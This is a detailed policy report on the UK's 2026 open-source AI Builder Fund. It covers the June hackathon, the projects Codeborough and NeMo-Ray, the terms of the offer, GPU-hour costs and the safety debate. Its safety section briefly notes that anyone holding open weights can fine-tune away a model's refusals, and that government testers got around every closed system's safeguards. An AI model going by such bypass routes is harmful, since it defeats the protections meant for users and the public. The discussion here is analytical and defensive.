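A fair comparison would weigh the fees for a closed model against the cost of the computers and engineers an open one needs. Which is cheaper depends mainly on volume. A service that answers millions of similar questions can justify its own machines and staff, while an office with a few hundred users usually can't. The Tony Blair Institute accepts that ready-made products will be cheaper for some general purposes and opposes quotas for open source in government purchasing.

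i.AI's own record includes a warning. It built Redbox, an open-source tool that helped civil servants to analyse complex documents. Most of them turned out to want basic, secure access to a language model, which commercial suppliers were increasingly able to provide, and the Redbox project has since closed. The institute still counts i.AI as a success because the team moved on to work that the market wasn't doing. That is a reasonable defence, but building Redbox still took staff time, and free model weights would not have saved it.

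### Whether they bring influence

Supporters also argue that a country without a leading AI company can gain influence by making things that everyone else uses. Lwin points to China, whose open releases spread around the world and helped persuade the American government to encourage open models in its 2025 plan. Britain can't copy this directly, because China's influence comes from large models that are expensive to train.

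The AI Security Institute's testing tools are a better model for Britain. The best known, Inspect, is free software for running tests on AI models, and Narayan said that governments, companies and academics around the world use the institute's tools. A government team that writes the standard test has some say in what counts as a safe or capable model, even if every model it tests is foreign. This work needs good engineers and years of steady maintenance, but fairly little compute.

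The state has a sound economic reason to pay for such work. A company that gives its software away can't charge the people who benefit, so it will tend to do too little of this work. Maintenance suffers most, because keeping an old program secure earns little recognition. In 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a small open-source program for keeping records of what software does, put governments and banks worldwide at risk. The Tony Blair Institute concludes that public money usually achieves more when spent on maintaining widely used tools than on creating new ones.

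That reasoning gives much less support to a prize for new prototypes, because many will have no users and those that succeed may attract private investment anyway. Foreign companies can also use whatever British taxpayers fund, but this is a loss only if Britain gets too little in return. The likely return is experience, since people who have adapted a model once can do it again for a British employer if they stay in the country.

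### What Meta and Nvidia gain

Meta has helped fund much of the British case for open source. It paid for the fellowship and for Public First's report. In July 2025 it and the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, launched another report, which urged the government to treat open source as a serious option. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, so giving models away loses it few sales but hurts companies that charge for access to theirs. Developers who build on Llama also improve it, write software that works with it and become people Meta might hire. Goodwill among ministers is also useful to Meta, which regularly faces regulators over its use of personal data.

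Nvidia, which co-hosted the June hackathon, gains more simply, by selling the chips. A few huge AI companies can bargain hard over prices, and some, such as Google, design their own chips, but thousands of smaller organisations running open models can do neither. Every team that learns to build on Nvidia's hardware and software also becomes a little less likely to switch to a competitor, a form of the vertical lock-in that worries the Tony Blair Institute.

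These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and the critics have interests too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned at the Delhi summit that open biological models "could help people create new pathogens". OpenUK replied that open source threatens OpenAI's profits. It does threaten them, but that doesn't answer Altman's warning, and OpenUK has its own interest because it exists to promote open technology.

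### The safety objection

The main safety objection to open-weight models is that once people have copied the weights, the developer can't get them back, however dangerous the model turns out to be. Most models have some training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to comply, using the same cheap methods a hackathon team would use to make it better at reading planning documents. The developer can't see this happening on someone else's computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these problems, alongside the benefits of open models for researchers and for developers with little money.

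One reply is that closed models aren't secure either. The AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried, although some newer ones took them far longer. This narrows the difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it, because the company behind a closed model can fix a weakness for all its users at once and can ban a customer who abuses the model. Nobody can do either for weights that people have already downloaded.

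The Tony Blair Institute argues that openness often improves security, because more people can look for faults and because armies and intelligence agencies can run models on their own networks. Its main evidence is that open-source software runs on warships and satellites. That is good evidence about software, where the danger is a hidden flaw that publication helps people find. But a model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if it has no hidden flaws.

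Developers could also remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. In 2025, researchers from the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, did this with text relevant to biological weapons. The finished model resisted long attempts to fine-tune the knowledge back in, far better than models trained only to refuse. The defence is partial, because the model could still use such information if a user supplied it. It also depends on the original developer, so a British team that downloads a Chinese or American model cannot control how the training data was filtered.

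Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, which gives governments and companies some time to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do. But that is very little time for a hospital or a water company to replace vulnerable systems.

These concerns apply to companies that train and release powerful models, and much less to a small application built on a model that is already public. If a team fine-tunes a public model to sort repair requests for a council and publishes the result, a would-be attacker gains nothing, because they could already download the original and still could if the team were refused computing time.

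A few projects, such as tools for designing proteins or finding flaws in software, should get a proper review before anyone publishes their weights, because fine-tuning on specialist material can give a model abilities that it lacked. UKRI already checks applications for AIRR time for "compliance concerns", and a reviewer could easily add a question about such abilities.

Privacy is a more likely problem for the sort of project the government wants to encourage. Models can memorise parts of the text they learn from, and a determined user can sometimes extract them. A team that fine-tuned a model on patients' letters and then released the weights could expose personal details to anyone who downloaded them, and could not take them back. The team could avoid this by publishing its code and keeping the weights private, but the result would then not be open-source AI in the strict sense.

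## The hackathon and the offer of June 2026

Only developers who had taken part in Hack for Impact, a hackathon held in London from Friday 5 to Sunday 7 June 2026, could apply to the Builder Fund. DSIT said afterwards that it had hosted the event with Nvidia, though Nvidia's event page names four sponsors and DSIT is not among them. The format was Nvidia's. The company also ran a hackathon in Toronto with the same three themes, the same desktop computers and that city's open data, as Grace, one of the judges there, describes in *What I Learned Judging NVIDIA Spark Hack Toronto*.

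Teams had to build "agentic" applications, in which a language model decides what steps to take and calls on other software to carry them out. The applications had to use open models and run on a machine in the room. Each team could borrow a desktop computer for the weekend, either Nvidia's DGX Spark or HP's ZGX Nano. Both have a GB10 chip and 128 gigabytes of memory that the processor and GPU share. That is more memory than an H100 has, although the GB10 is much slower. HP and the computer retailer Scan sponsored the hardware, Nebius provided cloud computing, and ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, provided models.

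Teams could choose economic systems, public services or urban operations as their theme. All had to start from open data published by the City of London, the capital's central financial district, though some went well beyond that data. Nvidia and Scan each offered a DGX Spark as a prize, HP offered a ZGX Nano, and there were smaller prizes too. The event page doesn't mention time on public supercomputers, so most teams probably entered without knowing it might be on offer.

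The government said the event had brought together "hundreds" of open-source AI developers from across the UK. Nvidia had limited it to 40 teams of three to five people, and at least two of the winning teams had fewer than five members, so there would have been fewer than 200 competitors under that limit. The organisers may have raised the limit, or the government may have counted mentors, judges and staff.

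"Open-source AI developers" is also a generous description of the competitors, since the entry rules required open models but didn't require anyone to publish their code. Competitors came from employers and universities including Imperial College London, Cambridge, Leeds, the BBC and J.P. Morgan, according to Loughborough University's *Loughborough computer science researchers win award at National AI Awards*. Petros Andreou, a member of the Loughborough team, said that managers had dominated other hackathons he had attended, while this one was full of founders, practitioners and PhD students. i.AI, the government team that would later mentor the winners, also had people competing.

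### The four named winners

The government named four winning projects: Codeborough, WaitWise, Stella and NeMo-Ray. Nvidia and its sponsors each had their own judges and prizes. Codeborough, the Loughborough team's project, won a graphics card for the best use of Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. That led a DSIT official to invite the team to a ceremony at the AI Summit on 10 June, where Narayan, a minister, introduced its work.

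There were probably more than four winners, since the press release says they "include" these projects. Brunel University London's *Brunel Students Celebrate Success at NVIDIA Hackathon and National AI Awards* (2026) describes a winning team of two Brunel students, a Brunel graduate and a student from Cardiff, but doesn't name their project. One team member, Aman Sah, also received an individual award from the minister.

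#### Codeborough

Codeborough answers questions about public facilities in London, such as where to find the nearest library or an accessible toilet. The user types or speaks a question, and a Nemotron model running on the desktop machine interprets the request and calls a search tool. The tool, which is ordinary code, turns the place name into a position on the map and searches council data files for the closest match. The model then puts the result into a sentence. Because the locations come from the files and not from the model's memory, the model has less opportunity to invent a library.

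The team built it in under 24 hours, and the project's public code page, *Codeborough* by pedroandreou, describes its faults. The project covers only 8 of London's 33 local authorities, because the other 25 don't publish the locations of their facilities as open data. By default it finds the nearest polling station, although voters in Britain have to use the one their council assigns them. An optional connection to an outside service can look up the assigned station.

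Codeborough also suggests walking routes that it rates as safer, partly by counting nearby cameras and grit bins. The cameras monitor traffic, as the team acknowledges, so they are weak evidence that a street is safe to walk at night.

Privacy is the project's main selling point. When someone speaks to Codeborough, it sends the recording to ElevenLabs for transcription, and its walking directions and polling station lookup can also contact outside services. An operator can turn all of these off and use a transcription model on the machine instead. Only then do a user's questions and location always stay on the device, as the code page promises.

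The government says Codeborough provides "real-time information", but the code page describes stored files that somebody has to refresh and doesn't mention a live source. The page says the most useful contribution would be data from another borough. Supercomputer time can't supply that, because a council has to publish the data first.

#### NeMo-Ray

NeMo-Ray is a simulator for planning what to do when mobile masts fail, and it has no satellite link of its own. *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), the press release for the minister's speech, misleadingly says that NeMo-Ray uses satellites to keep 999 services running when masts fail, "protecting coverage for 300,000 frontline responders". The 300,000 are the police officers, firefighters, ambulance crews and others due to move to the Emergency Services Network, a new system that will run on the mobile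 company EE's 4G network.

The mistake is easy to make because the team's own page, *NeMo-Ray* by Harrishayy, mentions "keeping emergency services connected" in its opening. According to the rest of the page, the software builds a three-dimensional model of London from map data, places EE's masts in it, and traces how radio waves travel between the buildings and bounce off them to map signal strength in squares of 25 metres. A user can then switch off a mast and ask a Nemotron model what to do. The model can find the area that has lost its signal, work out where to send a mobile mast on a trailer with a Starlink satellite terminal, estimate how long it would take to arrive, and check which satellites are overhead.

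A second part of NeMo-Ray looks for the smallest number of new permanent masts that would fill the gaps in coverage. It treats this as a "set cover" problem. Each possible site *j* gets a variable *y*ⱼ, which is 1 if a mast goes there and 0 if not. The software minimises the total number of masts, Σ*y*ⱼ, while keeping every gap within reach of at least one new mast. For an area covering the City of London and Canary Wharf, it proposed 49 masts to fill 53 outdoor gaps, only four fewer than one mast per gap.

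The team reports that its plan filled all 53 gaps, but it tested the plan in the same simulation. The main list of masts dates from May 2012, when EE's network was still divided between Orange and T-Mobile. The software can also show more recent mast positions that volunteers have collected. Before relying on the predictions, a network planner would want to compare them with signal measurements from the street. EE could supply an accurate list of masts.

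Still, it is an impressive amount of work for one weekend, and it addresses a real need. The team says the UK Space Agency is already running a procurement, funded until 2030, on how satellites could fill gaps in the emergency network. It would have been honest to describe the project as a promising planning tool.

#### WaitWise and Stella

Much less is known about the other two projects. WaitWise identifies patients who get lost between departments while waiting for planned NHS treatment, for example because nobody has arranged the next step. It then drafts a memo to the clinician and a letter to the patient. Stella looks for grants and reductions in business rates (the tax on commercial property) that London shops could claim but haven't, and drafts the claims. It also uses live transport, roadworks and weather data to warn shops when they might have fewer customers.

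The press release doesn't explain how either tool works, and it is unclear whether either team has published its code. WaitWise would be harder to turn into a public service than Stella. Waiting lists are confidential, so the team almost certainly built its prototype without real patient records. To develop it further, the team would need a hospital willing to share those records and clinicians to check the results. If the tool missed a patient, that person could come to harm, and a wrongly drafted letter could frighten someone. Stella's mistakes would be less serious, though a shop owner who submitted an incorrect claim might have to repay the money.

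#### Are they open source?

The code for Codeborough and NeMo-Ray is open source, under the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences respectively. Neither code page describes any training or fine-tuning. The teams wrote software around Nvidia's unmodified model, so whether the AI itself is open depends mostly on how Nvidia released the model.

Both projects also rely on ElevenLabs' closed voice service. NeMo-Ray depends heavily on Nvidia too, which supplies its ray-tracing software, optimiser and language model, as well as the computer it was built on. Codeborough is easier to move because its search tool works with any model and the team explains how to replace Nemotron. Running it on a different type of computer would still take some adjustment.

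### The speech of 10 June and the "£500 million"

Narayan's speech at the AI Summit was about who controls AI. According to Computer Weekly, he said the public too often heard "a story of AI inevitability" and that Britain had always preferred agency. Open source was his main example. He argued that the best tools would come from people who "ship code, share it and let others make it better", and he traced a British tradition of openness from the World Wide Web to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This simplifies the history a little, because Tim Berners-Lee, who is British, invented the web at CERN, near Geneva, and the London laboratory that developed AlphaFold belongs to Google.

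The speech also announced a competition to design better-looking data centres, run with the Royal Institute of British Architects, and guidance on using robots safely alongside people at work. Its measures for open-source developers were the Builder Fund, a mentoring scheme and a board of young developers.

The conference organisers published their own account the next day. The AI Summit London's *UK Minister of AI Kanishka Narayan Outlines Bold Vision* (2026) wrongly put the package at "more than £500 million", a thousand times the figure in the press release and in Computer Weekly's report of the speech. Somebody probably misheard or mistyped the number, perhaps confusing the package with the Sovereign AI Fund, which has up to £500 million. The account also dated the speech a day late, to 11 June.

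They also describe an "AI incubator" that would give practical support. This is i.AI, which already existed, though its offer of mentoring was new. The "dedicated open-source builder teams featuring top UK talent" don't match anything in the government's announcement, and neither does a "new open-source AI platform developed with 10 UK AI partners", which was to start with voice technology. The platform looks like a garbled account of the Dev Board, which also has ten places and is supposed to give developers a voice in government. Narayan may have mentioned a separate platform, but neither Computer Weekly nor the government reported one.

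The organisers also said Narayan had announced another £4 million for the Spärck programme, a government scholarship scheme for AI students. This isn't in the press release either, but it is more believable because the organisers quote him directly on how the money would help scholars into jobs and startups. If they are right, the extra money for scholars is worth about eight times the Builder Fund, which he announced in the same speech.

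### The terms of the Builder Pack

The press release left out most of what a team would need to know before applying. i.AI provided some of that information on 19 June, when Alford described what was now called the Builder Pack.

| | Press release, 10 June | i.AI's post, 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 160,000 GPU-hours, worth over £500,000 | 160,000 GPU-hours; 10,000 to 20,000 per project |
| Who gets it | the strongest projects from the hackathon | selected hackathon teams with a credible route to further development, especially those with a social or public benefit; UKRI must find them eligible |
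| Mentoring | i.AI experts for hackathon winners | i.AI experts for selected teams, which have to apply |
| Dev Board | ten UK-based developers under 30, chaired by Narayan; roundtables during 2026 | the same, marked "coming soon" |
| Cash | none | £10,000 from Mozilla's charitable foundation, divided between the mentored teams |

The limits per project mean that the fund could support between 8 and 16 projects. If 40 teams took part, between a fifth and two-fifths of them could receive support, which is a very good success rate for a public funding competition. The limits also mean that the fund was never intended only for the four projects the government had named, since giving each of them the maximum of 20,000 GPU-hours would have used only half of it. Government Transformation's *DSIT backs open-source AI to tackle public sector challenges* described those four as the ones that would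 benefit, which was a natural way to read the press release.

Winning the hackathon didn't guarantee compute or mentoring. On 10 June the fund was described only as "for the strongest projects". Nine days later, teams had to apply for compute and mentoring separately, and could presumably get one without the other. This was reasonable, since some winners may not have wanted to continue and others may not have needed a supercomputer. But the offer was a weaker commitment than Narayan's promise not to leave good projects stuck at the prototype stage.

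Small companies could already request awards of this size through AIRR's Rapid Access route. The fund's main advantages were therefore a reserved supply of computing power and few competitors. The fund might also have helped teams that the ordinary routes turn away, but the post says only that applicants "have to pass UKRI eligibility checks", without explaining what the checks cover.

That detail could decide who benefits. The normal rules require the project lead to have a contract with an eligible organisation. Codeborough could probably meet that requirement, because one of its three members is a research associate at Loughborough. The Brunel team, with students at two universities and a recent graduate, might not have been able to, even though a minister had given one of its members an award. Teams of friends with day jobs elsewhere, which are common at hackathons, would have had the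 same difficulty.

#### Selection

The two criteria in the June post can favour different teams. A team with a company, a customer or an investor can most easily show a "credible route to further development". The teams whose work would most benefit the public may have none of these, because the people they want to help can't pay. Alford gives priority to social impact in the wording, but doesn't say how much weight each criterion carries or who will decide.

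DSIT also seems to have described the purpose differently to different people. i.AI wanted the projects to become "reusable public AI assets", while Loughborough University understood that DSIT would support "the future commercialisation" of Codeborough. A project can serve both aims, as many companies sell services around free software. But the two aims lead to different decisions, such as whether to spend the first few months recruiting more councils or preparing something to sell. The Codeborough team owns its intellectual property, so it could make that choice itself unless the terms of an award restricted it.

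#### The stipend

The only cash in the offer was the "£10k Builder Stipend", which was a single £10,000 stipend, not £10,000 for each team. The text describes the support as "split between the teams selected for technical mentoring". If i.AI chose only the four named winners, an equal split would give each team £2,500, or about £830 for each of Codeborough's three members. With eight teams, each would get £1,250. By comparison, the fellowship that Meta paid for in 2025 would refund up to £85,000 for one person's salary.

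The money came from a charity, while the government contributed computing time it had already paid for and the time of staff it already employed. The post's entry on the stipend ends with "Stipend support distributed", where other parts of the offer have an application link. This could mean that Mozilla had already paid out the money, or only that nobody needed to apply for it separately.

A few hundred pounds may still help a student who would otherwise need a summer job, but it won't persuade someone to leave a salaried job. Even with free compute, a team has to spend weeks preparing data, writing code and finding users, and most of the offer depends on somebody else paying for that time.

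#### The Dev Board

The Dev Board changed the least between the two texts, but its purpose narrowed. The press release said the board's members would influence "how AI is used and developed", and Narayan said the board would put them at the heart of the government's open-source strategy. The June post said they would shape "DSIT's open-source AI ecosystem engagement", which mostly means how the department deals with developers. They would meet ministers, officials and the AI Strategy Team for practical discussions during the year.

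Having a minister as chair would give the members unusually good access to government, but it would also make the board depend on that minister staying in post. Neither text says how DSIT will choose the ten members, whether they must have attended the hackathon, or whether anyone will publish their advice and the government's response. Without published advice, outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether the board had changed anything.

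The age limit gives students and young founders a chance to speak to ministers, which they rarely get. But it excludes many of the people who have maintained an open-source project for ten or twenty years. They know the most about what happens after the first release, when the original developers lose interest and security problems appear, which is the stage the package was meant to help with.

#### What the terms leave out

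Both texts call the projects open source, but surprisingly, neither requires teams to publish anything, lists acceptable licences or sets a deadline for releasing code. A team that used its GPU-hours to fine-tune a model could publish the surrounding software and keep the new weights private. Patient privacy might justify that for WaitWise, but the government could have asked teams to publish by default and explain any exceptions. UKRI may have put such a condition in its offer letters.

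Neither text states how long an award would last. This matters because a team of three or four people with other commitments uses computing time slowly, and the ordinary routes allow only three months for awards of this size. The texts also do not state which supercomputer the teams would use, when applications would close or whether DSIT planned to repeat the offer after another hackathon.

The offer also includes nothing about who would run a finished tool. The stated aim was to take projects "from prototypes to public AI tools", and a public tool needs a computer that stays on, a person who answers complaints and an organisation that is legally responsible for it. AIRR awards are temporary. Codeborough could run on one desktop machine in a council office, but a council would still have to buy and maintain the machine. i.AI's mentors could advise on this. They might also know which departments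 or councils have a use for a project, and an introduction could easily be more useful to a team than the GPU-hours.

The government didn't say how it would judge the results. It could have chosen a simple measure, such as how many projects had regular users a year later or how many public bodies had adopted one. GPU-hours used would be the easiest figure to collect but one of the least informative, because a badly designed training run can use as many as a good one.

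### First reactions

The response to the announcement was fairly small and friendly, and most reports stayed close to the press release. ITPro's *The UK is betting big on the power of open source AI* had an enthusiastic headline for a fund worth half a million pounds, but it was the only report to include an outside opinion. Andy Whitehurst, chief technology officer of the French IT services company Sopra Steria, called the fund and its support programmes "a positive step" towards getting prototypes into use.

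Whitehurst doubted they would be enough to make Britain the first choice for AI companies. He mentioned economic uncertainty, "constraints around data use" and the small size of the British market. He said these problems would be worst for companies that need large and varied datasets or work across borders. He thought the country needed control over important technology and data, room for AI businesses to grow, and a steady supply of skilled people.

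His point about data applies to the hackathon projects, though their problem is often more basic than regulation. Codeborough can't cover most of London because most boroughs don't publish the information, even though no law stops them from publishing where their libraries are. WaitWise does face legal limits, and should, because it deals with medical records. The government could help every team working on local services fairly cheaply by paying councils to publish their data in a common format.

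The small home market is a more serious obstacle for a company than for an open-source project. A volunteer in Toronto or Berlin can adapt Codeborough for free by replacing the London files with their own city's, and the code page explains how. That spreads the tool but earns its makers nothing. A team that wants to make a living from it would have to sell to British councils, which have little money and buy slowly, or build a business abroad. If the team went abroad, the UK might lose the developers of a successful open-source project that its government had helped to create.

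The offer's size also limits how many people it could affect. More than 38,000 developers in the UK contributed to an open-source project in the first quarter of 2026, according to OpenUK figures quoted by ITPro. Sixteen teams of five would be 80 people, or about 0.2% of that number. This comparison somewhat understates the offer's reach, because most of those developers don't work on AI and many contributed only once. But someone who had maintained a widely used AI tool for years couldn't apply for the compute if they had missed the hackathon.

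ITPro didn't report a government response to Whitehurst's criticisms. Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, set out different priorities in its *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026). She argued that Britain should focus on agents, developer tools and customising existing models, and avoid spending heavily on large new ones. The hackathon fits that advice well, since all four named projects are applications and Codeborough runs on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for building agents that OpenUK says was created in London.

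Brock also wanted a British foundation to look after existing open-source projects. In the United States, the Linux Foundation does this for many of the world's most important programs. It holds their assets, manages how decisions are made, and organises standards and training. Brock complained that Britain keeps handing its inventions to American organisations to manage and profit from. A British foundation would have needed an annual budget, but it could have given the hackathon teams a permanent home for their code and someone to call after the mentoring ended.

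## What 160,000 GPU-hours can do

The government's valuation of the Builder Fund works out at about £3.13 per GPU-hour, or $4.25 at $1.36 to the pound. Most customers paid less than that for similar chips in 2026. The H100 is the closest match to Isambard-AI's GH200 chips. An index of actual H100 deals with specialist GPU rental companies stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers who commit for longer pay less. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers, put one-year contracts at $2.35 in March in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The comparison site GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed the GH200 itself at $2.29, but it also listed an H100 at 16 cents, so its headline prices are a poor guide to what most customers pay.

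| Price used | Dollars per GPU-hour | Value of the whole fund |
|---|---|---|
| Government valuation, June 2026 | 4.25 | £500,000 |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | 3.53 | £415,000 |
| H100, actual deals, October 2026 | 2.74 | £322,000 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | £276,000 |
| GH200, comparison site | 2.29 | £269,000 |

The official figure is therefore on the high side, though a hackathon team would probably pay more than a large customer because it would want only a few GPUs for a few months. The cheapest contracts last a year or more and typically require a 25% deposit. In the months before the announcement, the team might not have found any GPUs to rent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks H100s rented without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026. During such a shortage, guaranteed hours can be more useful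 than their value in cash.

An award of 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours is worth about £31,000 to £63,000 at the official rate, and £20,000 to £40,000 at the October price for actual deals. A higher valuation makes the award look more generous, but it could hurt companies because it raises the contribution they must make under the subsidy rules. If UKRI used the October price, the contribution from a small company developing a product with the full 20,000 hours would fall from about £76,000 to about £49,000.

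### Share of the national supply

The Builder Fund's 160,000 GPU-hours are 0.34% of the 47.7 million that Isambard-AI could supply in a year, or enough to run the whole machine for about 29 hours. The Open Access call for scientific projects offered fifty times as many GPU-hours as the fund, and its largest possible award was nearly nine times the size of the fund.

The Builder Fund's 8 to 16 projects would also be a small addition to AIRR, increasing its project total by 1% or 2%. About 900 projects and 2,000 users came through AIRR's application website between July 2025 and February 2026, according to *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026), a talk by one of the people who run Isambard-AI.

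The government later planned a larger scheme for small companies. In July 2026, the *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 each in computing time from commercial providers. Officials aimed to choose around 20 projects, which could cost up to £8 million in total. One full award would be worth about 80% of the Builder Fund's official value.

Because the fund is small, it also took little computing time from other users. An award on Isambard-AI gives a team a budget of hours but reserves no chips for it. Each job joins a queue in which "all users are treated equally", according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. When a team isn't using its hours, other people's jobs can run instead. Other users would therefore lose at most the equivalent of 29 hours of the whole machine's time over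 the life of the scheme, and less if the teams didn't use all their hours.

### Training a model from scratch

Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, so it does about two FLOP per parameter. In training, it then has to work backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. This gives a simple rule:

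*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the total FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The rule leaves out some of the computation, especially with long documents, so real training runs need somewhat more.

At the precision most developers use for training, a GH200 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second. No training run reaches that speed, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data, but a well-run one can manage 40%. A 20,000-hour award then provides:

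20,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.85 × 10²² FLOP

For a model with 7 billion parameters, each token takes 42 billion FLOP. The award would therefore cover about 680 billion tokens.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, one of the few fully open models, was trained on almost 6 trillion tokens, about nine times that amount. All 160,000 GPU-hours together would cover 5.4 trillion. So even if the whole Builder Fund went to a single model and no runs failed, it would fall slightly short of reproducing this small model, which is already free to download.

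The Swiss model Apertus, trained on the same type of chip, provides a check on the 40% assumption. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule. The main run took over 6 million GPU-hours, so the chips averaged a little under 30% of their top speed. At 30%, a full award would train the 7-billion-parameter model on only about 510 billion tokens. A hackathon team might use its chips more efficiently than the Apertus run did, though, because a job on eight or twelve chips avoids most of the delays of connecting thousands.

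Training from scratch could still make sense for a very small model for data that existing models handle badly, such as readings from an unusual sensor. A model with 100 million parameters could train on 100 billion tokens in about 42 GPU-hours, but finding enough readings to fill that many tokens would be difficult.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning needs far less. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters to summarise objections to planning applications, using 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. Going through the examples three times means processing 150 million tokens. By the same rule, that takes 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 5 GPU-hours at 40% of top speed. Small jobs often run less efficiently, but even at 10% of top speed this one would take only about 20 GPU-hours. At that rate, a hundred versions would use 2,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of the smallest award.

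Measured figures lead to the same conclusion. A 10,000-hour award would cover the prompt-safety study's 109 GPU-hours more than ninety times, even if a GH200 were no faster than a gaming card. Teaching the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to follow instructions would use just over a third of a 20,000-hour award, but teaching it to reason in steps would take nearly five such awards. With one award, a team could use the reasoning recipe only on a much smaller model, and could hardly develop a recipe of its own.

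For most hackathon projects, 10,000 GPU-hours would be plenty, and many teams would struggle to use them. Some kinds of work, such as reinforcement learning, do use a lot of computing time even without a huge model. A team could also have a large model write thousands of training examples for a small one, or run dozens of open models through a long test to see which makes the fewest mistakes. All of these need people who know how to set them up.

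They also need good examples to learn from or test against. Writing the 50,000 planning summaries would take a person over 4,000 hours at five minutes each. Confidential records would be even harder to use. In February 2026, Alam listed AIRR's approval process for sensitive data as "in progress", which would have mattered to a team like WaitWise that works with hospital waiting lists.

#### Working on Isambard-AI

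A supercomputer is less convenient than a desktop machine. Jobs in the main queue can run for at most 24 hours, so a longer training run has to save its progress and resume in a new job, which may have to wait. The limit stops long jobs from holding up everyone else and lets staff install security updates, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*. Developers can experiment live on a small pool of chips, but each hour on a GPU there counts as 1.5 GPU-hours. A developer who kept one GPU open there for an eight-hour day would use 12 GPU-hours, a trivial amount for a team with 10,000.

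In its *Resource Management Model*, BriCS asks projects to spread their hours evenly, because a rush at the end would be unfair to others. This doesn't suit volunteers very well, since they tend to do little for weeks and then a lot over a few free days. When a project ends, its members have 30 days to copy their files elsewhere before BriCS may delete them, and BriCS keeps no backups.

Isambard-AI's processors use a design called Arm, so programs built for ordinary Intel or AMD processors don't run on it without changes, and newcomers can lose days to this. The hackathon teams should be able to move much of their software across fairly easily, because the desktop computers they borrowed in June also have Arm processors and Nvidia GPUs.

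### Running a public service

Running a public tool on one four-GPU node all year would use 35,040 GPU-hours, 75% more than the largest award. Running it on a single GPU would use 8,760, which even the smallest award would cover if it lasted a year, but awards of that size usually last three months.

Isambard-AI is unsuitable for running a public service. Jobs are limited to 24 hours, so the service would stop at least once a day, and the replacement job might have to queue. Under its *Access Terms*, the University of Bristol promises no particular level of availability, may turn the system off, and accepts no liability for the consequences.

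The published rules seem to exclude live services, though none mentions them by name. Users may work only on the research project for which they won the time. BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* also forbids them from giving access to anyone who isn't entitled to it, and members of the public using a live service, such as a Londoner looking for the nearest library, are not part of a research project. On the Rapid Access route, UKRI supports only development "prior to market launch". A short trial with volunteers could probably count as research, but a permanent service could not.

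#### The ban on commercial use

The terms also ban "any commercial use" of Isambard-AI, which is strange because the government offers the machine to startups. The ban comes from the conditions of the grant that paid for the machine. The extract from those conditions in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* names AI safety researchers, universities, non-profits and public bodies as the intended users. It still refers to the Frontier Model Taskforce, an early name for what is now the AI Security Institute, so it probably dates from before ministers decided to let companies use the machine.

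Users also have to promise that they won't do their research for "private or commercial consumption or gain". Nearly every startup hopes to gain from its research, so this promise could be a problem even for a company that argues that developing a product is research and only selling it is commercial. UKRI obviously doesn't intend to exclude the companies it invites to apply, but a team that planned to sell its tool would be wise to get written permission.

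The same terms require anyone who uses Isambard-AI to share the useful results of their research with the public, and "all results must be freely made available for wider societal benefit". Neither announcement of the Builder Fund required teams to publish anything, but a team that used its award on Isambard-AI would have had to publish something, though exactly what is unclear. The rule doesn't specify a licence, and a company could claim that a written report satisfies it while keeping its fine-tuned weights private. Teams also keep the intellectual property in what they make.

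#### Paying for it afterwards

Nobody in the Builder Pack had agreed to pay for hosting. At the October price for actual deals, one GPU would cost about £17,600 for a year, and four about £70,600. Mozilla's £10,000 stipend, if it all went to one team, would pay for one GPU for just under seven months.

A tool with few users can be much cheaper to run because it doesn't need its own GPU. Many companies host open models and charge by the token. A tool that answered 1,000 questions a day at 2,000 tokens each would use 2 million tokens a day. SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $5 per million tokens for its staff's AI tools, which would come to about £2,700 a year here. A small open model would usually cost far less. But users' questions would go to an outside company, which removes the main attraction of a private tool like Codeborough.

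Alternatively, a council could run the tool on a desktop machine in its own office, which would cost a few thousand pounds plus upkeep. A council could afford to host a modest tool either way, so finding a willing council is probably harder than paying for the chips.

### What the fund adds to existing routes

For a small company that took part in the hackathon, the fund mainly offered a better chance of getting an award. The company could have got an award of the same size through Gateway or Rapid Access, and it could have applied more than once, because UKRI doesn't limit how many applications an organisation can make to either.

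Those odds matter most on Gateway, where a good application can still lose in the draw. UKRI doesn't automatically reconsider unsuccessful applications, so a team that loses would have to apply again. With 160,000 hours set aside for a few dozen teams at most, a good project from the hackathon would be much less likely to miss out by chance.

The fund also had different criteria. Gateway applicants have to explain the "novelty or innovation" in how they use AI. That is reasonable to ask of researchers, but awkward for a team that has connected an existing model to a council's list of toilets, since such a tool can be useful without being new. The Builder Fund asked for a credible way to continue the project and gave priority to social benefit, which suits practical tools much better. These criteria may be its most worthwhile addition, although UKRI could do the same by changing a few lines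 in the Gateway rules.

#### People without an organisation

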